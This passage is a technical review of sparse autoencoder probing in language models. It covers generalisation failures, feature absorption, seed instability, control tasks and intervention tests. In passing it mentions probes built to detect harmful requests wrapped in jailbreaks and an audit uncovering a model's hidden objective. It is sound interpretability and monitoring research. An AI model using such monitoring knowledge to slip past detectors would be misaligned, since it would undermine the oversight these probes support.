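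The covariate-shift tests included translating texts and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not fire on the French phrase. The near-perfect score on English texts showed only that the latent detects an English phrase, which is narrower than the concept.

The researchers also tried to improve SAE probes by removing latents that seemed irrelevant. For three of the tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how well their descriptions fitted the task. Keeping only the top one raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. For "living room", the latent ranked last, which was described as being about laboratory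 equipment, slightly outperformed the top-ranked one on the French texts.

When positive examples are scarce, adding negative examples may be a simpler remedy than using SAE probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers.

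### Why the first results looked better

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had earlier published a more favourable post about this work, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" SAE probes beat the ordinary classifiers in 27% of comparisons across just over 60 datasets and various training sizes, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. The post now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

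A win rate can make a method look more useful than it is. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes. A win also helps a researcher only if they can tell beforehand which method to use.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the test AUC of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each will score higher half the time. The higher of the two scores will be on average $0.01/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.006$ above the true value, so adding the second method appears to help even though it doesn't. Choosing between them on separate validation data removes this bias.

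The real experiments had a similar problem. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh say they had been excited about wins on some very noisy datasets, but could not reliably predict from validation scores which method would win. The earlier post did not consistently favour SAEs, though. Its scarce-data comparison picked the best ordinary classifier by test AUC, which made that baseline harder to beat.

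Label noise remains the most plausible exception to the negative results. In the later paper, the SAE probe still has the higher test AUC on many datasets with noisy labels, though not on average.

Newer SAEs are not clearly better for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs generally reconstruct better at a given sparsity. Probing accuracy rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant, and any improvement in the hard conditions was slight and uncertain. Variation between datasets could be hiding a small real gain. Still, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness, and they would like SAEs to be trained for downstream performance even if reconstruction gets somewhat worse.

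### Studies that favour SAE probes

Some of the positive results come from probes that combine information from every token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probe used each latent's highest value across the prompt, and the ordinary probe used the highest value of each entry in the residual stream. The ordinary probe is a weak baseline here because individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything.

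Kantamneni and colleagues tried a stronger one. An attention probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and scores a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

On a random sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary last-token classifiers 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods included attention probes and both the SAE and ordinary methods could use either pooled or last-token versions. In an attention probe, the vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe detects in each token.

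Pooling therefore seems to help SAE probes, but less than it appeared to in the first comparison. The three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a few datasets may account for the whole pattern.

Gallifant and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), also reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones, on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over tokens, reduced each to on or off, and let the classifier use all of them, whereas their ordinary probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing latents to on or off made their own pooled probes worse, but they used only 128 latents, so they did not repeat the full method.

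The positive and negative results need not conflict. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the studies differ in their representations, pooling, choice of latents, classifiers and baselines. It also warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since studies on both sides tested it.

SAE probes do best when the SAE has a latent for the concept. In the earlier post, Subhash and Josh found that whether a single latent could do the task by itself roughly predicted how well SAE probes compared with ordinary ones. A 2024 code-generation study fits this pattern. Adam Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and beat the baselines when labelled data was scarce. A regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE could easily capture.

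### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published negative results in 2025. They wanted a probe that recognises when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. They expected sparse probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less able to rely on accidental patterns.

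They used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 training examples. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. Some looked harmful but weren't, such as prompts that only asked the model to list synonyms for words in a harmful request.

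The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples. The best single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit that data well and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

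To find out whether the SAE had lost relevant information, the researchers also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these performed than a probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | New data, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

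For the original SAE, the out-of-distribution drop is about 27 times the drop on familiar prompts. If the drops are differences in AUC, as they appear to be, the probe on the reconstruction had an out-of-distribution AUC of about 0.95. It would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with less than 0.1% for the ordinary probe. Reconstruction had removed something the classifier needed, but a standard held-out test would barely have shown it.

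Because the linear probe's score was nearly perfect, this task could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. Smith and colleagues also note that they used the SAE to remove misleading patterns from their data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They were unsure why sparse probes generalised worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The SAE may also have latents for misleading patterns that are as good as its latents for the real signal.

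The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' failed attempts to use SAEs for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering them. They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability, but did not call them useless.

### Whether the tests are fair

Demian Till, commenting on the study of 113 datasets, argued that even a probe on an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary classifier. The researchers used one layer for every task, and the model may not represent a concept such as logical entailment linearly at that layer, or at any layer. An ordinary classifier could still combine many weakly related features, while a sparse probe could use only a few.

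Suppose 1,000 independent features each shift up or down by 0.1 standard deviations, depending on the label. An ideal SAE has one latent for each feature. A probe that adds up $k$ of these latents has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$, which is 66% for 16 latents and 87% for 128. A linear probe on the raw activations can use all 1,000 features and reach 99.9%, so the sparse probe is less accurate even though the SAE represents every feature correctly.

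Till suggested letting every method choose among several layers. A respondent agreed that using one layer somewhat favoured ordinary probes but expected that allowing several would make little difference. The choice of layer cannot explain the DeepMind result, since a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly at the layer DeepMind used. Harmful intent could still be a combination of many features at that layer.

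Current SAEs also do worse than ordinary probes when the features are linear by design. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE architecture reached about 0.88. A poorly chosen layer or a vague concept cannot explain that gap. The gap does not refute Till's argument, which concerns an ideal SAE.

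Some of the loss comes from sparsity. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used an SAE that keeps only 64 active latents. Because this discards information, they also trained probes on the latents' values before the cutoff. Using about 1,000 of them worked well, but a probe with that many inputs is much harder to interpret than one with five.

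Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, had a different objection to the DeepMind experiment. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and a perfect SAE would not guarantee that they do. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that the gap was large enough to suggest the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

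### Explaining a classifier

A readable probe might be worth some loss of accuracy, especially if it helps people notice that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. The best evidence for this comes from faulty datasets.

In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 on this task that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In three datasets on news topics, a single latent had an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the SAE had excellent latents for these concepts.

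An ordinary logistic regression probe could reveal the punctuation problem too. When the researchers ran theirs on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because a public website already had descriptions and examples for its latents. They also thought this check might miss a misleading pattern that was only the probe's second or third most important.

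The second case involved CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent with an AUC of 0.76 seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label did look wrong, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

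A classifier that perfectly learned CoLA's labels would get every one of those sentences wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right. The latent's lead on them could therefore partly reflect a weaker fit to the original labels. It was not merely guessing, since its accuracy over all 1,000 sentences was about the same as the other methods'. The language models' judgements also depended on the wording of the question, as Subhash and Josh noted. In any case, checking where the ordinary probe most confidently disagreed with the labels also turned up clearly ungrammatical sentences.

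Descriptions of latents can be misleading too. The punctuation latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". A latent with an AUC of 0.989 for places in Italy had a description about researchers' names. To explain a classifier, people need to look at the texts its latents fire on.

A classifier that uses latents can still learn the wrong thing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, shows that SAE latents are also susceptible to shortcuts, which are patterns that identify the source dataset instead of the malicious content.

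Researchers can inspect readable latents to find problems in the data, then train a more accurate ordinary probe to make the predictions, as the DeepMind team did. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that similarly leaves the text classifier in place. It ranks latents by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them, so that users can look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes.

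### Finding concepts nobody labelled

Training a supervised probe requires having a concept in mind already, whereas an SAE might reveal something unexpected. While checking their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, although the study of 113 datasets suggests that examining an ordinary probe closely might have been enough.

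A probing benchmark cannot measure this kind of discovery, because its evaluators choose the concepts in advance. An SAE could score poorly on all 113 datasets and still have a latent for an important problem that no dataset covers, and a high score would not show that it had one.

Marks thought discovering unanticipated problems accounted for perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value. He saw more value in controlling which cues a model relies on when no labelled data isolates those cues. He and his colleagues had earlier reduced a classifier's reliance on gender, without gender labels, by having people identify and remove gender-related latents. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task, so he became less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

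For discovery, too, SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods. Marks and his colleagues ran an auditing exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, proved a good alternative to SAEs. Subhash and Josh suggest a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time, where having latents and their descriptions ready to use might give SAEs an advantage.

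## Whether a feature that predicts a concept is one the model uses

A latent can predict a label without representing the concept the label names or affecting the model's output. Researchers nevertheless often treat a predictive latent as evidence about how the model works. If one latent separates French texts from English ones, for example, they may assume that it represents French and that the model uses it when writing French.

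A researcher can show that the latent predicts the label by scoring it on held-out texts and comparing the score with a suitable baseline. To show that the latent means "French", the researcher must check when it fires on text of all kinds and look for French text on which it stays at zero. To show that the model uses the latent, the researcher must change it and observe what happens to the output. A k-sparse probe tests only prediction. Researchers who probed language models before SAEs existed faced the same limitation and developed some of the tests below.

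### Control tasks

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

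The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
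| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network also learns almost all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

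Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the tags, which makes the task little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it seemed the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

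In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. Sparse probing benchmarks label whole texts. If each text gets a random label, a probe cannot predict the labels of new texts, so control accuracy is about 50% for any probe. A one-latent probe can also memorise very little, because it fits only a weight and an intercept. The greater risks are the search over thousands of latents, whose effect can be measured with random and frozen baselines, and shortcuts in the data.

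A different control can detect whether a probe relies on a known shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. On average, the real probes beat the shuffled controls by 0.284 in AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

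The same design would have exposed the latents that predicted news topics from text length, because a probe on such a latent would score about as well after the labels were shuffled among texts of equal length.

### Predicting a label without sharing its meaning

Suppose a latent fires on accented letters. On a dataset where 95% of French texts and 5% of English ones contain them, it identifies French with 95% accuracy. Held-out texts from the same dataset have the same pattern, so testing on them would not reveal that the latent detects accents rather than French. The evaluator needs English texts with accented words like "café" and French texts without accents. If accents were equally common in both languages, accuracy would drop to 50%.

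A latent can also be broader than the label. One that responds to all Romance languages would detect French perfectly if the other texts were in English and German, and its errors would appear only if the dataset included another Romance language, such as Spanish.

Balanced datasets understate the share of a latent's firings that occur on ordinary text without the concept. If a latent fires on 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, then with equal classes its accuracy is 90%, and 90% of the texts it fires on are positive. But if only 10 texts in 1,000 are positive, it fires on 9 of those and on 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the texts it fires on are positive. A researcher who read a random sample of those texts would probably not name the latent after the concept.

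Reading such samples is still the most direct check on meaning. According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, automated tests that start from a one-sentence description make it hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the latent.

### Feature absorption

Samples of a latent's firings also can't show the cases where it should fire but doesn't. Some of these misses are systematic because of feature absorption, the distortion that the Matryoshka design discourages. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption by testing which latents identify the first letter of a word, a task that has known answers and that the model can perform.

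In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

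The researchers then tested whether the model used that component. They prompted the model for the word's first letter and measured how much higher it scored S than the other letters. Deleting latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent. When they first removed the S direction from the latent's decoder column, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

A short calculation shows how much the training objective rewards this arrangement. Let $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular feature directions of length one. The activation on "short" is $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$, and on any other S word it is $f_S$. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, consider two latents:

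| | Encoder direction | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_S - \delta f_{\text{short}}$ | $f_S$ |
| "Short" | $f_{\text{short}}$ | $f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S$ |

On "short", the two latents have values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_S + (f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S) = f_S + f_{\text{short}}.$$

It is perfect for every $\delta$. If a fraction $p$ of tokens are "short" and a fraction $q$ are other S words, the average $L_1$ penalty is proportional to

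$$p(2-\delta) + q.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". This proof lets the second decoder column grow longer than one. If training holds its length at one, the "short" latent's activation must grow to $\sqrt 2$ at $\delta = 1$, and the penalty falls only to 0.27, which still favors absorption.

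The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a probe. Of 1,000 tokens, half start with S. Ten common S words, each appearing ten times, have latents that absorb the S direction.

| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | 400 | 100 |
| Does not | 10 | 490 |

Accuracy is 89%, precision is 98% and recall is 80%. These are good scores, but all 100 misses are on the same ten words. If misses were random, the chance of missing "short" five times in a row would be $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. With absorption, the latent is certain to miss it all five times. Whether misses are random or systematic matters more than the accuracy to someone who uses the latent as a monitor.

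A slightly larger $k$ does not solve the problem either. Adding the "short" latent recovers ten tokens and raises accuracy to 90%, but reaching 99% takes all eleven latents. Chanin and colleagues contrast this with ordinary feature splitting, in which two latents divide a concept in an easily understood way. In another SAE, for example, one latent detected words starting with a lowercase "l" and another those starting with a capital "L". They count a split when an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, and the "short" latent would raise it by only 0.012.

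They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the spelling information to later tokens.

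Absorption can worsen while sparse probing accuracy stays about the same. For one ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents, Ghosh and colleagues report that the absorption score rose from 0.29 to 0.44 as training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. One-latent probing accuracy went from 0.797 to 0.819, a change within the test's noise. These results are compatible because the absorption test uses first letters and the probing test uses other concepts.

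Training does not always reach the solution that the penalty favours. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features. None of them learned merged features, but none recovered all the true features either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5–0.7, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings, so merging may occur in others.

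### Equal scores from different latents

If latents were the units the model itself uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. The two SAEs had the same 8 billion training tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

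The researchers paired the two SAEs' latents one to one, as GT-MCC pairs columns with features, once using encoder directions and once using decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama-3-8B, the figure was 30%. Even when the researchers compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

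Latents without a match tended to have worse descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91. The closest latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. One training run can therefore miss a latent that people would find meaningful.

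The overlap between SAEs fell when they had more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict definition when they varied the amount of data. After 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents, although only 2% met the similarity threshold. In two of their three example pairs (from a ReLU SAE), the matched latents have the same index in both runs, which suggests that the runs began with the same weights. That may account for much of the agreement.

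Delisle and Tan prove that low overlap is possible even with perfect reconstruction. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction, $x = a v$. Choose a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and define two decoder columns

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u.$$

If $a$ is positive and both latents equal $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the reconstruction is exactly $av$. Another pair handles negative $a$. A second SAE can do the same with a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. The cosine between any column of the first SAE and any column of the second then has size $\cos^2\theta$. At $\theta = 80°$ this is 0.03, so a test that matches columns by cosine would find no matches. But the latents take the same values in both SAEs, so a probe that predicts whether $a$ is large would score the same on either.

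Real activations are not this simple, but something similar may explain part of the disagreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared SAEs across many seeds, models and architectures in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The latents that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but as a group they occupied much the same subspaces in every run. Training apparently finds those subspaces reliably but divides them into latents differently.

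*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two encoders with the same decoder can satisfy the same bound on reconstruction error and still activate different latents. So a high probing score can show that a latent from one training run tracks a concept, but not that the model uses that latent in its computation. Finding the latent again with other seeds would make it less likely to be an accident of training, but would still not show that the model uses it.

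### Removing information the model may not need

Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that distinguishes what a probe can predict from what a model uses. They trained models on datasets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

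Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's final-layer activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until probes did no better than always choosing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

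BERT's word accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
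| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy about 25 points above guessing, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of information the model uses, since removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but this is weak evidence of use, because it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points.

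Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six are too few to rule out a correlation. The phrase results also depend on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did in the table. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random deletion. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last one.

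### Deleting and steering latents

The same approach works on SAEs, where researchers can delete a latent, or steer the model by increasing the latent's value, and measure the change in output. This can provide evidence that the model uses the latent, which no probe can provide, but both operations can give misleading results.

Deleting a latent the model uses can leave the answer unchanged if another latent can take its place. Suppose the model answers correctly when the total support from its latents exceeds 2, and two latents each contribute 3. Deleting either one leaves 3, which is still enough, but deleting both changes the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found little effect when they deleted single neurons that predicted gender or occupation, and one possible reason is that other neurons compensated.

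Deleting a latent can also do harm unrelated to the concept. Removing one of the "tiles" that jointly represent a dominant direction damages GPT-2 because it breaks a cancellation. Deleting random latents of similar size gives a baseline for such damage. Chanin and colleagues' projection test is more specific, because it checks whether the effect comes from the part of a latent that points along the concept.

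Steering shows how the model responds to a direction, which may not be how it normally uses the latent. A latent with a cosine of 0.2 to the true direction can produce the full effect when set to five times the usual strength, but this also pushes the activation far in unrelated directions. A steering effect is better evidence that the model uses the latent if it appears at strengths the latent reaches on ordinary text, and if random directions of the same size do not produce it.

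What an intervention shows also depends on which output researchers measure. SCR and TPP have reliability problems, and they show only what a separate classifier uses. RAVEL runs the model, but some partly random SAEs match fully trained ones on it, so an intervention can work even if the SAE hasn't learned the model's own features.

### The case for probing

Probing takes much less compute than intervention. Scoring 65,000 latents on 4,000 texts takes 4,000 runs of the model, because each run gives the values of all the latents. Deleting each latent separately on each text would take 260 million runs. Gradient methods can approximate the effects of deletion with far less compute, but probing is still a sensible way to choose which latents to test. Elazar and colleagues likewise treat ordinary probing as the first step of their method, since removing a property makes sense only if a probe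 can detect it.

Some evidence also links prediction and use. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when a probe could extract that property easily. But he also cites a study in which the layers where probes did well did not match those that mattered in further training, so the link is not dependable.

Probing can also disprove the claim that a latent tracks a concept. If a linear probe on the raw activations succeeds but the best of all the latents does poorly, no single latent tracks the concept on those texts, however convincing its description. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that none of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested matched a linear probe at identifying first letters, and they identified absorption while trying to explain why.
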